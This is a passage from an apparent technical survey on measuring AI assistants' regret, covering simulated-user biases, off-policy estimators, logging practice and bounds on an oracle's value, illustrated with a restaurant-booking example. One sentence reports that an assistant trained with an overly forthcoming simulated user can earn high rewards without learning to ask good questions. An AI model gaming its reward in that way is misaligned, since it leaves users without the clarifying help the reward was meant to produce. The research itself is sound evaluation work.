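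Simulated users can also be too good at spotting mistakes. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026), one GPT-based simulator disputed an assistant's challenge to the user's opinion 21% of the time when the assistant was right and 49% when it was wrong. Real users did so 19% and 24% of the time. An assistant tested with this simulator would therefore get many more chances to correct itself than with real users. Three other simulators reacted more like people to being challenged or endorsed, so this behaviour needs checking for each simulator. In search tests, a prompted simulator in *AutoSim* (2026) similarly overestimated the quality of the results by 0.136 on a scale from 0 to 1 where real users' own queries found few relevant pages.

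### Simulators that learn from old conversations

Even a simulator trained on real conversations can give the wrong value for a new assistant. *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to labels such as "easily frustrated" or "made a purchase" that developers assign after reading a finished conversation. The assistant in that conversation may have caused the frustration, but the simulator learns to treat it as part of the user's character.

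In their example, a shop's assistant recommends one of two items. Users buy the first item 80% of the time when it is recommended, and the second 20% of the time. The old assistant recommended each equally often, so half of its conversations ended in a purchase. A simulator trained on those conversations with "purchase" as a label learns that half of all users buy. A new assistant that always recommends the first item has a true success rate of 0.8, but the simulator's estimate is still 0.5. The old assistant's regret relative to the new one is 0.3, but the simulator's estimate of it would be zero.

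Tennenholtz and colleagues recommend fixing only what is true of the user before the conversation begins, or updating the user's state after each message. RegretBench fixes the user's intent and manner in advance, which avoids this bias. Tennenholtz and colleagues also found that simulators stick to their roles too faithfully, and RegretBench may still have this problem. Prompted models scored 0.90 for matching a profile of how a user thinks, while the real people whose conversations the profiles came from scored 0.72. A simulated user told to be vague may be vague more predictably than any person.

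### What this does to measured regret

An overly helpful simulated user can make regret appear higher or lower than it is. Suppose that one real user in five gives a useless answer when asked about the branch, and the assistant then books A. Asking is worth 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.56 − 0.10 = 0.652, but would appear to be worth 0.70 if simulated users always answered clearly. Always booking A would then appear to have a regret of 0.14 against the best uninformed assistant, instead of 0.092. The assistant that asks would appear to have a regret of only 0.10 against the oracle, instead of 0.148.

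Now suppose the simulated users always answer clearly but also name the branch in half of their requests, while real users never name it. An assistant that follows the request when it names a branch and otherwise books A would earn 0.68 in the simulation, and the planner would earn 0.75. The measured regret would be 0.07, half of the 0.14 it would be if the simulated users never named the branch. Measured regret therefore understates the harm of not asking when simulated users volunteer more than real users do, and overstates it when they answer more clearly.

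*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) reports that if the simulated user reveals the goal in reply to any generic question during training, the assistant can earn high rewards without learning to ask good questions. The paper's simulator therefore gives details only when a question is specific and relevant.

Sounding human is a poor guide to whether a simulator can be trusted. In tests of search systems, Zerhoudi (2026), in *SimEval-IR*, found a correlation of only 0.09 between how hard a simulator was to distinguish from people and how accurately it ranked the systems. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, planted ten faults in simulated users, such as approving broken work or forgetting a requirement. Four existing sets of checks each caught at most six faults, and all four missed a simulated user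 who favoured one assistant, even though this changed the rankings. The researchers' own checks caught all ten, but the researchers designed them after seeing where the others had failed.

For now, the safest course is to follow Zhou, Sun and colleagues, who recommend using simulated users to compare many assistants, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. When calculating regret, the people's results should replace the simulated ones in both the planner's value and the assistant's, because a planner that expects clear answers will ask questions that real users don't answer clearly.

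## Estimating an untried assistant's value from logs

Recruiting people to test every new assistant is slow, and a bad assistant can waste their time or money. Dou and colleagues call tests with real users the gold standard for long conversations, but a costly one. A deployed assistant, however, produces a log of what real users asked for, what it did and the outcomes. *Off-policy evaluation* uses interactions collected under one policy, the *logging policy*, to estimate the value of another.

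Suppose the restaurant assistant usually books A without asking, and its developer wonders whether it should always ask. The true value of always asking is 0.70, but nobody has released an assistant that does so. If the current assistant occasionally asks, its log contains a small sample of the conversations the new one would have. An evaluator can estimate the new assistant's value from that sample if the log records the right information.

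### What to record

*Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes a Microsoft service that learns from logged decisions. For each decision, the service stores the context, the action, the reward and the *propensity*, which is the logging policy's probability of choosing that action. For an assistant based on a language model, the context is everything in the model's input, including standing instructions, the conversation, remembered facts and tool results. The log should also identify the version of the model, instructions and tools, because an update to any of them can change the propensities even if users' requests stay the same.

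The service records each decision when it happens, because reconstructing it later can introduce errors. On the news site MSN, separate processes kept updating data such as readers' browsing histories, so a later lookup could return different data from what the policy had used. Editors also sometimes locked a story in place, overriding the policy's choice, and typical systems record only the override. A filter that replaces some of an assistant's replies creates the same problem, so the log should include both the reply the model chose and the one the user saw.

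Rewards arrive after the decision, some later than others. Agarwal and colleagues found that clickbait stories could temporarily look better than they were because clicks on them arrived quickly. Their service therefore waits the same length of time after every decision before using the result. A restaurant assistant needs a similar delay, because a user may thank it immediately but discover only on Friday evening that it chose the wrong branch. The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) adds that rewards may be lost or attached to the wrong decision.

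If an assistant always books A, its log contains no information about asking, however long it runs. Developers can prevent this by randomising some decisions. In the simplest scheme, epsilon-greedy, the assistant picks an action at random with a small probability and otherwise follows its usual policy. If the restaurant assistant picks at random between booking A, booking B and asking in 30% of sessions, and books A in the rest, it books A in 80% of sessions overall, books B in 10% and asks in 10%.

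Randomising here slightly lowers the average value to users, from 0.56 if the assistant always booked A to 0.542 under this logging policy. Asking in a tenth of sessions adds 0.014, but booking B in another tenth subtracts 0.032. A developer who expected B to be a poor guess could have randomised only between booking A and asking. Asking 20% of the time would have raised the average value to 0.588 and doubled the number of sessions with data on asking. SoftMax, another common scheme, makes a similar adjustment automatically because it gives actions with higher estimated value a higher probability.

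### Propensities, unshown responses and saved states

*Counterfactual logging* means recording what an evaluator needs to judge actions that the assistant did not take in a given case. An evaluator can use logged propensities, the probabilities with which the assistant chose its actions, to estimate how users would have fared if it had taken those actions in different proportions. This evidence is strong because it comes from real users' outcomes, but it covers only actions that the assistant sometimes took.

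A developer can also have a new assistant write a response to each logged request without showing it to the user. The developer can then measure how often the new assistant asks a question and how long its messages are, and a person or another model can rate the text. But the user never reacts to these responses. If the new assistant asks which branch the user meant, for example, the developer can't learn from the log what the user would have answered, whether the question would have annoyed them, or how the rest of the conversation would have gone.

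A saved state lets a developer return to the middle of a task and run a different action. For example, the assistant could start from a state saved just before the booking and try branch B on a test copy of the booking site. This would show whether the software can complete a booking at B, which a log of bookings at A cannot show. It wouldn't show how the user would have felt about the result, because the saved state contains the files and the conversation but not the user.

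The snapshot has to be complete. *SPROUT* (2026), a training method for software agents, pairs the saved files with the agent's context from the same moment. Its agents are not allowed to leave programs running in the background, so everything that persists between turns is on disk, and a new virtual machine can continue from there. *RippleCP* (2026), which measures how much checkpoints help coding agents, saves the files and the transcript but not running programs or open tool sessions. Because the agents behave randomly, *RippleCP* repeats unstable comparisons instead of relying on one pair of runs. In the restaurant example, a single attempt at each branch for a user who wants B would show no difference 20% of the time, because even the correct booking fails that often.

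A snapshot can be incomplete even when it looks complete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states from an agent benchmark whose tools can fail at random. They continued each run with a fixed script instead of a language model, so that any difference had to come from the restoration. Five copies restored from each snapshot always agreed with one another, but they diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

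The snapshots did not include the position of the random-number generator that determined which tool calls failed. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved that too, every restored run matched the original. They would have missed the fault if they had compared the restored runs only with one another, or compared only final scores, which never differed. An evaluator who wants average values may not need an exact match, as long as failures are equally common in the restored runs. An exact match matters for estimating what would have happened in a particular session.

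### Reweighting logged outcomes

Saved states and unshown responses leave out the user, so most estimates of a new assistant's value to real people start from propensities. Let p(a|x) be the probability that the logging policy takes action a in situation x, let π(a|x) be the same probability for the new policy, and let r(x, a) be the average reward. If r(x, a) doesn't depend on which policy chose the action, the new policy's value in situation x is

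sum over a of π(a|x) × r(x, a) = sum over a of p(a|x) × [π(a|x) / p(a|x)] × r(x, a)

The right-hand side is an average under the logging policy, in which each reward has the weight w = π(a|x) / p(a|x). An evaluator can therefore take the n logged sessions, multiply each reward by its weight and average the results:

inverse propensity estimate = (1/n) × sum of w × r

Horvitz and Thompson published the idea in a 1952 paper on sampling. For a policy of always asking, each logged session in which the assistant asked has a weight of 1/0.1 = 10, and every other session has a weight of zero. The estimate is *unbiased*, meaning right on average, if the propensities are correct and the logged assistant sometimes took each action the new policy might take.

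The propensities matter most when they vary between users. Suppose half of the users are new customers and half are regulars. Asking is worth 0.70 for new customers but only 0.50 for regulars, who expect the assistant to remember their branch and are more easily annoyed, so the average is 0.60. If the logging policy asked 18% of new customers and 2% of regulars, nine-tenths of the sessions with a question would involve new customers, and the unweighted average over all sessions with a question would be 0.68. Weighting new customers' sessions by 1/0.18 and regulars' by 1/0.02 gives the two groups equal influence and brings the estimate back to 0.60.

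The inverse propensity estimate can behave strangely in small logs. If the original restaurant assistant happened to ask in three of ten sessions and all three bookings succeeded, the estimate would be (3 × 10 × 0.9) / 10 = 2.7, although no session can be worth more than 1. The weights should average 1, but here they average 3. Swaminathan and Joachims, in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, correct for this by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of sessions:

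self-normalised estimate = (sum of w × r) / (sum of w)

This gives 0.9 for the ten sessions, and the estimate always stays within the range of rewards in the log. It is slightly biased in small logs, but the bias disappears as the log grows. When all the weights are equal, as they are for a policy of always asking, the formula averages the outcomes of the sessions in which the assistant asked.

One could also train a model to predict the reward of each action and skip the weights altogether. The prediction may be wrong, however, especially for actions that are rare in the log. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, combine the two approaches. Let q(x, a) be the predicted reward, and q(x, π) its average over the actions the new policy would take. Then

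doubly robust estimate = (1/n) × sum of [q(x, π) + w × (r − q(x, a))]

The first term is the prediction, and the second uses logged outcomes to correct its errors. The estimate is right on average if either the predictions or the propensities are correct. If both are slightly wrong, the bias is small because it is the average product of the two errors. Dudík and colleagues tested the estimator on nine classification datasets from which they had hidden most of the answers. With correct propensities, the doubly robust and inverse propensity estimates were both unbiased, but the doubly robust estimates varied less. The linear prediction model alone had a much larger bias. According to *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026), the doubly robust estimator has become a default choice in many studies.

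### How much a log of 10,000 sessions reveals

The restaurant assistant asks a question in about 1,000 of 10,000 sessions. The reward after a question is 0.9 with probability 0.8 and −0.1 with probability 0.2, so its average is 0.70, its standard deviation is 0.4, and its average square is 0.65. The inverse propensity estimate varies partly because some bookings fail and partly because the number of questions varies. Its standard error is the square root of (10 × 0.65 − 0.70²) / 10,000, or about 0.025.

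Self-normalising removes the variation in the number of questions, which leaves a standard error of 0.4 / √1,000, or about 0.013. A direct trial in which all 10,000 users got the assistant that asks would have a standard error of 0.4 / √10,000 = 0.004. The log would need to be ten times as long for the self-normalised estimate to be as precise.

The table adds a prediction model that estimates the value of asking as 0.60. It also shows what happens if the log records the propensity of asking as 0.08 instead of the true 0.10.

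| Method | Standard error | Average estimate with the correct propensity | Average estimate with 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Inverse propensity | 0.025 | 0.70 | 0.875 |
| Self-normalised | 0.013 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Doubly robust | 0.013 | 0.70 | 0.725 |
| Direct trial | 0.004 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The prediction is a fixed number, so it has no standard error, but it is wrong by 0.10. The doubly robust estimate is off by only 0.025, even when both the prediction and the recorded propensities are wrong. Self-normalising removes the error completely here because every session with a question has the same wrong weight. It would not if the recorded propensities were too low for some users and too high for others.

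The developer mainly wants to know whether asking beats booking A. Self-normalised estimates of the two values differ by 0.14 on average, with a standard error of about 0.014, so this log would almost certainly be enough to tell. The 0.14 is the avoidable part of the regret, and the other 0.10 depends on an oracle that never appears in the log.

A direct trial is more precise for one new policy, but the same log can be used to evaluate many. Suppose the developer has 100 rules about when to ask. A trial that divides 10,000 users among them has 100 users per rule and a standard error of about 0.04 to 0.05 for each. The log gives a standard error of about 0.013 or better for each rule, if the reward predictions are good. Agarwal and colleagues show that the data needed for a given precision grows only with the logarithm of the number of policies. They cite a calculation that a log could evaluate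 a billion policies with as much data as 21 ordinary trials would collect. This assumes that conditions stay the same, but on MSN they often changed because breaking news could affect what readers wanted.

Before relying on a log, evaluators can check the average weight, which should be close to 1. *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods* (2016) stresses that inverse propensity scoring needs accurate propensities, and errors in them often move the average away from 1. In the restaurant log, the average weight for always asking would usually be within 0.03 of 1 if the propensities were correct, but the wrong propensity of 0.08 would raise it to about 1.25, far too high to be due to chance. The average can also fall below 1 because the new policy takes actions missing from the log. The self-normalised estimate then loses its guarantee, as *Multi-Objective Recommendation via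 Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) explains.

Another check is the *effective sample size*, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For an assistant that always asks, it is about 1,000, or 10% of the log. *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (2020) recommends rejecting any estimate when this share is below 1%.

Some evaluators cap large weights to make estimates more stable, but a cap introduces bias. Capping the weights at 5 would lower the inverse propensity estimate for always asking from 0.70 to 0.35.

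Using a log to choose the best of many policies creates a further problem, which Swaminathan and Joachims call *propensity overfitting*. In their example, a policy chooses one of k actions and earns 2 for the correct one and 1 for any other. The logging policy chooses at random, and no situation occurs twice in the log. A policy that repeats every logged choice gets an inverse propensity estimate of at least k. With 100 actions, the estimate is at least 100, although no policy can earn more than 2. The self-normalised estimate can't exceed 2, which is another reason to prefer it.

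### Why long dialogues defeat reweighting

So far the assistant has made one decision per session. Precup, Sutton and Singh (2000), in *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, extend the method to tasks with several steps by multiplying the ratios for all of them:

w = [π(a₁)/p(a₁)] × [π(a₂)/p(a₂)] × … × [π(a_T)/p(a_T)]

Suppose the new assistant follows a fixed rule over ten turns, and at each turn the logging policy has an even chance of doing what the rule requires. The logging policy then matches the rule at every turn in only (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024 of conversations. A log of 10,000 conversations contains about ten that match, each with a weight of 1,024. If rewards vary as much as they do after a question in the restaurant example, the standard error is about 0.26 for the inverse propensity estimate and 0.13 for the self-normalised one. The effective sample size is 0.1% of the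 log, well below the recommended minimum. Obtaining 1,000 matching conversations would take a log of about a million, or about a billion if each conversation had twenty turns.

The problem also affects assistants that behave similarly. If the logged assistant asks a question with probability 0.5 at each turn and the untried one with probability 0.6, the average squared weight grows by a factor of 0.6²/0.5 + 0.4²/0.5 = 1.04 per turn. The effective sample size is about 68% of the log after ten turns and 2% after 100. A language model makes hundreds of choices in a single reply, because it writes one token at a time. If every token added the same factor of 1.04, a reply of 500 tokens would reduce the effective sample size to about one 300-millionth of the log. A language model's natural randomness is therefore a poor substitute for deliberate randomisation over a few actions.

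Precup and colleagues reduce the variance by weighting each reward only by the ratios up to the moment it arrives, since later actions cannot affect it. If the assistant asks a question at turn two, the penalty for taking the user's time is weighted by only two ratios. The booking succeeds or fails at the end of the conversation, so its reward is still weighted by all ten.

*Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) instead compares how often each policy reaches a given state and takes a given action there. This helps when many routes lead to the same state. For example, an evaluator could pool hundreds of different conversations that reach the point where the assistant knows the branch but has not booked the table. But two transcripts are rarely identical, so the evaluator must first decide which differences to ignore. If a conversation has already annoyed the user, pooling it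 with a pleasant one could bias the estimate.

### Treating a prompt or tool choice as the action

Evaluators can avoid multiplying token probabilities by studying a larger decision. In Kiyohara, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data*, the action is the choice of a prompt, and an unchanged language model then writes the text. The probability of seeing a particular prompt and text is

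(probability of choosing the prompt) × (probability that the model writes this text given the prompt)

The second factor is the same under the old and new policies, so it cancels out of the ratio. This leaves only the probabilities of choosing the prompt, which the developer sets.

If an assistant chooses one of three prompts at random at the start and keeps it for the whole conversation, the importance weight contains only one ratio, even after ten turns. About a third of sessions match any given policy that assigns each user a single prompt. However, researchers can use such a log only to learn which prompt suits which users, not how a different model would perform or what an assistant would achieve by changing its approach halfway through.

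With a long list of prompts, the weights become large again, and limiting them is often insufficient, according to *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces*. Because users react to the text they see rather than the prompt behind it, Kiyohara and colleagues pool evidence from prompts that lead to similar sentences when learning which prompts to choose. They report a fivefold improvement in an experiment with personalised film descriptions.

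An evaluator can also change one reply at a time. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) uses logged conversations to train a model that predicts the eventual result of a reply if the old assistant handles the rest of the conversation. Developers can use these predictions to improve individual replies without multiplying importance weights across turns. The predictions do not measure the value of an assistant that also behaves differently in later turns, so developers deploy the improved assistant, collect new conversations and repeat the process.

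### Learned simulators and similar responses

A *learned simulator* is used to predict how the new agent's runs would go, instead of reweighting logged runs. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, use logged runs to train a model of how an environment responds to an agent. The new agent chooses an action, the model predicts what the agent will observe next, and the two alternate until the task ends. The estimated value is the average predicted reward over many simulated runs.

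Liu and colleagues tested this on four benchmarks, including an online shop and a text-based household. The products of ratios spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude, far too wide for reweighting. The researchers compared the estimates with the agents' real performance by rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Across six comparisons, the learned simulator averaged 0.82. The self-normalised estimator averaged 0.48, although some of its apparent successes came from rounding errors, and plain inverse propensity scoring averaged −0.61.

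The test was fairly easy in one respect, because five of the six comparisons ranked a single trained agent against four versions of itself that took random actions 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the time. The uncertainty was also large, since there were only five items to rank. The correlation was 0.81 in the sixth comparison, which mixed versions of two trained agents.

As with simulated users, a good ranking doesn't guarantee accurate values, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. A simulator that overestimated every restaurant assistant by 0.10 would rank them correctly but put always booking A at 0.66 instead of 0.56. The regret of always booking A against the oracle's true value of 0.80 would then appear to be 0.14 instead of 0.24. Also, the environments in these tests are programs, and a user's reply to an unfamiliar question is probably harder to predict than a shop's next web page.

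Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, make use of unshown responses. They have human ratings of an older model's responses and want to know how people would rate a newer model. First, a group of small language models rates both sets of responses. These ratings contain errors, which Xiang and colleagues measure on the older responses by comparing them with the human ratings. They then use the errors to correct the average for the newer model:

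estimated value = average model rating of new responses + sum of w × (human rating − model rating) over old responses

The weights come from *optimal transport*, a method for matching one collection of points to another with as little movement as possible. A language model converts each response into a point so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. An old response gets a large weight if it lies near many new ones. The method doesn't require propensities, which is useful because companies that sell access to a model often don't reveal its response probabilities.

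In tests on comparisons from the website Chatbot Arena, a model's value was its probability of beating a pool of other models in human judgments. With one way of combining the small models' ratings, the new method's average error was 0.049 for GPT-4 and 0.010 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The doubly robust estimator, using ratios that Xiang and colleagues had to estimate, had errors of 0.088 and 0.065, and inverse propensity scoring had errors of 0.414 and 0.272. The new method also had the lowest average error on a second benchmark, RewardBench 2, although its results there varied much more between repetitions. When the researchers replaced the language model's measure of similarity with one that mostly counts words, the doubly robust estimator did slightly better in one of four cases.

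The method assumes that responses with similar meanings lead to similar rating errors. This assumption could easily fail for an assistant that takes actions. "I have booked branch A" and "I have booked branch B" are almost the same sentence, but only one of them may be what the user wanted. Liu and colleagues raise a similar concern about texts that differ only in a negation, and train their own measure of similarity on what happens next in the log.

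Learning can also be slow when responses differ in many independent ways. Halving the part of the error bound that depends on human ratings takes 2^d times as many ratings, where d is roughly the number of ways responses vary. If d is 10, that is about 1,000 times as many. Xiang and colleagues have tested only single responses and leave multi-turn conversations for future work.

### A health coach with seven users

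*Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (Ozolcer and Bae, 2025) applied several of these methods to a deployed assistant. Seven students uploaded data from their phones and wearable devices and discussed their sleep, activity and health goals with an AI coach over several days. The coach could search the web, run code to analyse the data, or send emails such as reminders. The log contained 23 sessions and 350 turns. The students rated 280 of the turns from one to five stars.

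Ozolcer and Bae treated each turn as a choice of tool (search, code, email or none) and style (concise or detailed), so they had eight possible actions to evaluate instead of every possible sentence. They estimated the value of four policies for choosing tools, including always using a tool and never using one. They used a doubly robust estimator that also corrects for missing ratings to estimate satisfaction, and the self-normalised estimator for an "objective" score based mainly on whether tools worked.

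The coach had not recorded its propensities, so Ozolcer and Bae trained models to reconstruct them from the log. The *expected calibration error*, which measures how far predicted probabilities differ from actual frequencies, was 0.050 for style but 0.157 for tools. With an error of that size, the reconstruction might give a 10% probability of using a tool in situations where the coach actually used one 26% of the time. Each such turn would then get a weight of 10 when it should get about 4. Ozolcer and Bae capped the weights at 50, which affected at most one turn in the log, and they acknowledge that the reconstructed propensities can bias the results.

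Always using a tool had the highest combined score, 0.304 (95% interval 0.001 to 0.524). Never using one scored 0.044 (−0.045 to 0.198). The intervals overlap, and they may be too narrow because they treat sessions as independent although only seven people took part. The ranking also depends on how the combined score weights its parts. On the unweighted objective score, never using a tool scored highest, at 0.328, and always using one scored lowest, at 0.229.

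The effects differed sharply between users. Ozolcer and Bae divided the students by health literacy and by confidence in their abilities. For students with high literacy and low confidence, always using a tool raised estimated satisfaction by 0.525 standard deviations compared with never using one. For those with low literacy and high confidence, it lowered satisfaction by 1.436 and the objective score by 0.315. An average over all users would hide this harm, so it makes sense to report each group separately. But with seven students in four groups, at least one group had only one student, so the difference between groups needs testing in a larger study before it can justify giving people different coaches.

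Ozolcer and Bae consider each turn separately and say they do not claim an unbiased estimate of long-run value. Their method estimates what would follow from a different choice at each turn, given the conversation the old coach had produced up to that point. A coach that always used tools would have changed the earlier turns too, and by turn fifteen its users might be better informed or tired of waiting for results. The log contains little evidence about such conversations, because the old coach used tools in up to 70% of turns between the fifth and the tenth but in only 26% from the fifteenth onward.

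## Why logs alone do not reveal the oracle's value

An evaluator with accurate propensities and enough sessions can use a log to estimate the value of many untried policies, as long as those policies base their choices on what the log records. The oracle bases its choices on the user's goal, which most logs don't contain. Collecting a longer log or running a perfect randomised trial doesn't solve this problem.

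Suppose the restaurant assistant's developer runs such a trial. For each user, the assistant flips a coin to decide whether to book A or B. It never asks which branch the user wants, because a truthful answer would reveal the goal. After millions of bookings, the developer knows the average value of each booking almost exactly, 0.56 for A and 0.24 for B. These two averages are consistent with an oracle value anywhere from 0.56 to 0.80.

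### Deriving the range

Every user belongs to one of four groups. Booking A would work out for some users and booking B would not, and for others it is the reverse. For the rest, either both bookings would work out or neither would. Let *a*, *b*, *both* and *neither* be the sizes of these groups as shares of all users. The trial shows that

a + both = 0.56

b + both = 0.24

An oracle that makes the right booking for each user succeeds with everyone except the last group, so

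V(oracle) = a + b + both = 0.56 + 0.24 − both = 0.80 − both

Each user gets only one booking, so the trial can't show what share of users would have been happy whether they got A or B. That share is between 0 and 0.24, because B works for only 0.24 of users. The oracle's value is therefore between 0.56 and 0.80, and the regret of always booking A is between 0 and 0.24.

The table shows three populations that would produce identical trial results. The assistant carries out 80% of bookings correctly in all of them.

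| | Population 1 | Population 2 | Population 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want only A | 70% | 55% | 40% |
| Want only B | 30% | 15% | 0% |
| Happy with either | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| Happy with neither | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| Value of booking A | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Value of booking B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Value of the oracle | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Regret of always booking A | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0 |

Population 1 is the one in the restaurant example. In population 3, everyone who would accept B would also accept A, so knowing the goal never changes the booking. A developer who had the assistant ask clarifying questions would help many users in population 1 and none in population 3.

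The derivation sorts users by how each booking would turn out, so its oracle knows chance outcomes as well as the user's goal. An oracle that knows only the goal can do no better than that one and no worse than always booking A, so its value lies in the same range. The table shows that its value can fall at either end.

*As Good as it Gets* (Shahn, 2026) proves a general version for medical treatments that either succeed or fail. The oracle's value is at least the success rate of the best policy based on recorded information. When there is a single decision and no other information, it is at most the sum of the treatments' success rates, or 1 if the sum is larger. No method can narrow this range without further data or assumptions. The value equals the lower limit when the best treatment would help everyone whom a worse one would help, and the upper limit when the treatments help entirely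 different people.

For a series of decisions, we can bound the oracle's success rate by working backwards from the last decision. In one of Shahn's examples, doctors start with treatment A or B and then choose C or D according to whether the patient has responded. Among patients who responded to A, C succeeds 32% of the time and D 4%, so an oracle would succeed with between 32% and 36% of them. Among those who didn't respond to A, the range is 10% to 12%. Half the patients respond, so the oracle's success rate when starting with A is between 21% and 24%. When starting with B, it is between 4.2% and 5.6%. The oracle's overall success rate is therefore between 21% and 29.6%. The best policy that uses only recorded information already achieves 21%, so perfect knowledge of each patient could add at most 8.6 percentage points.

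When outcomes are simply good or bad, averages alone can never prove that the best fixed choice has any regret. Graded outcomes can prove regret only against an oracle that also foresees luck. Suppose one kind of reply is always worth 0.5 to the user, while another is worth 1 to half of users and 0 to the rest. Either reply alone earns 0.5 on average, while an oracle that foresaw every outcome would earn 0.75. But if the second reply's value varies only because of luck, an oracle that knows the user's goal but can't foresee luck would still earn 0.5.

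### The share of users a change would harm

The limits on the *both* group are an example of *Fréchet bounds*, which describe how often two events can happen together given how often each happens separately. If the events have probabilities p and q, then

max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ probability of both ≤ min(p, q)

Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, uses these bounds to study the share of people who would be worse off after a change. Suppose half of a website's users click on a link under the old design, and half click under the new one. The change may have affected nobody, or it may have led half of the users to start clicking and the other half to stop. An experiment that shows each person only one design can't distinguish these cases.

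If the restaurant assistant switched from always booking B to always booking A, it would harm the users for whom only B works. An oracle would book B for these same users, so the harmed share equals the regret of always booking A. Kallus's formula puts this share between max(0, 0.24 − 0.56) and min(0.24, 1 − 0.56), which is again 0 to 0.24.

*Can the potential benefit of individualizing treatment be assessed* (Galanter, Carone and colleagues, 2022) derives the same range for the benefit of matching each patient to the better of two treatments. The work was motivated by depression, where some patients improve on a drug and others don't. That variation may have nothing to do with the choice of drug, so it doesn't show that different patients need different drugs. Similarly, a developer who sees an assistant fail 44% of the time could easily make the mistake of blaming all the failures on not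 knowing what users want.

### How intent labels settle the question

Now suppose the developer has a correct intent label for every user in the trial. Among the 70% who want A, bookings at A succeed 80% of the time and bookings at B are worth nothing. Among the 30% who want B, the reverse is true. The oracle's value is therefore 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.80, and the regret of always booking A is exactly 0.24.

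Kallus proves that the harmed share has a single possible value exactly when, among people with the same recorded details, at least one of the two options always has the same result. Intent labels meet this condition here because the wrong branch is always worth 0. For an oracle that knows only the goal, correct labels are enough even if the wrong branch sometimes pleases people, because the developer can use the trial to calculate each action's average result for each goal and pick the best action for that goal.

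An assumption can also produce a single answer. An evaluator who is certain that every user would accept only one branch can set *both* to zero and get 0.80 without any labels. The restaurant example includes this assumption, but a real trial's averages don't confirm it. The opposite assumption, that everyone who would be happy with B would also be happy with A, gives an oracle value of 0.56 and no regret. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) shows that an assumption of this second kind, called *monotonicity*, turns a range into an exact figure, but here that figure would be wrong.

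Details related to the goal can narrow the range. Suppose half of the users live near A and all want A, while the other half live near B and 60% of them want B. For the first half, booking A is worth 0.80 and booking B is worth nothing, so the oracle's value is exactly 0.80. For the second half, booking A is worth 0.32 and booking B is worth 0.48, so the oracle's value is between 0.48 and 0.80. Across all users, the oracle's value is therefore between 0.64 and 0.80, and the regret of always booking A is at least 0.08.

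Galanter and colleagues split the benefit in the same way. The assistant would gain 0.08 by using the address, and the trial data are enough to calculate this gain. It could gain between 0 and 0.16 more from knowing what the address doesn't reveal about the user.

The benefit of such details varies widely. *Bottleneck strata for bounds on probabilities of causation* (2026) cites a breast-cancer study of 192 patients in which researchers estimated the share of patients who would do well only with a particular treatment. Grouping patients by their characteristics narrowed the range from 0–23.7% to 0–16.8%. In Kallus's analysis of a French experiment on job counselling, personal details narrowed the ranges only a little, but enough to show that moving people from private to public counselling left some of them worse off. The move slightly raised average employment, and without the personal details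 it was possible that nobody was harmed. Including them raised the lower limit on the harmed share above zero.

### Actions that never appear in the log

A trial tries every action, but an ordinary log may be missing some. If the restaurant assistant has always booked A, the log contains no bookings at B, which the oracle would choose for 30% of users. Statisticians call this *deficient support*. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) proves that the inverse propensity estimate is then biased by exactly the average reward the new policy would earn from the missing actions, however long the log is.

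Even perfect intent labels don't fix this. Suppose the developer uses them to estimate the value of booking whichever branch the user wants. Users who want A contribute 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. Users who want B contribute nothing, because none of them got a booking at B. The oracle's estimated value is therefore 0.56 instead of 0.80, which makes always booking A appear to have no regret.

The error depends on where the reward scale starts, because the estimator treats every missing action as worth 0. If the developer scored success as 0 and failure as −1, always booking B would appear to be a perfect policy. When Sachdeva and colleagues shifted the rewards in one experiment from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0, policies trained with this estimator became much worse.

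Self-normalising happens to give the right answer of 0.80 in the restaurant example. It averages over the users who want A, and so assumes that bookings at B would succeed just as often. The log contains no evidence for that, but the average weight reveals the gap because it is 0.7 instead of 1. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that the missing 0.3 is, on average, the share of the new policy's choices that the log never contains.

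Sachdeva and colleagues compare three ways to learn from such a log: avoiding the missing actions, predicting their rewards, and limiting how often the new policy uses them. The first worked poorly in their experiments. The second worked well with a good model but deteriorated when the model had less information. They recommend the third, which is a sensible way to choose a safe assistant but doesn't help much with measuring regret. An oracle that may only book A is worth 0.56, and comparing the assistant with it would hide all the harm to users who want B.

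Narita, Okumura and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies*, found a way to learn from systems that never randomise. If an assistant always books the nearer branch, users just either side of the halfway point between two branches are similar but get different bookings. Comparing them shows which branch works better for people near that point. To extend the result to everyone else, the researchers assume that the difference in average reward between two actions is the same in every recorded situation. But the same action would then be best in all of those situations, whereas an oracle is useful only when different users need different actions.

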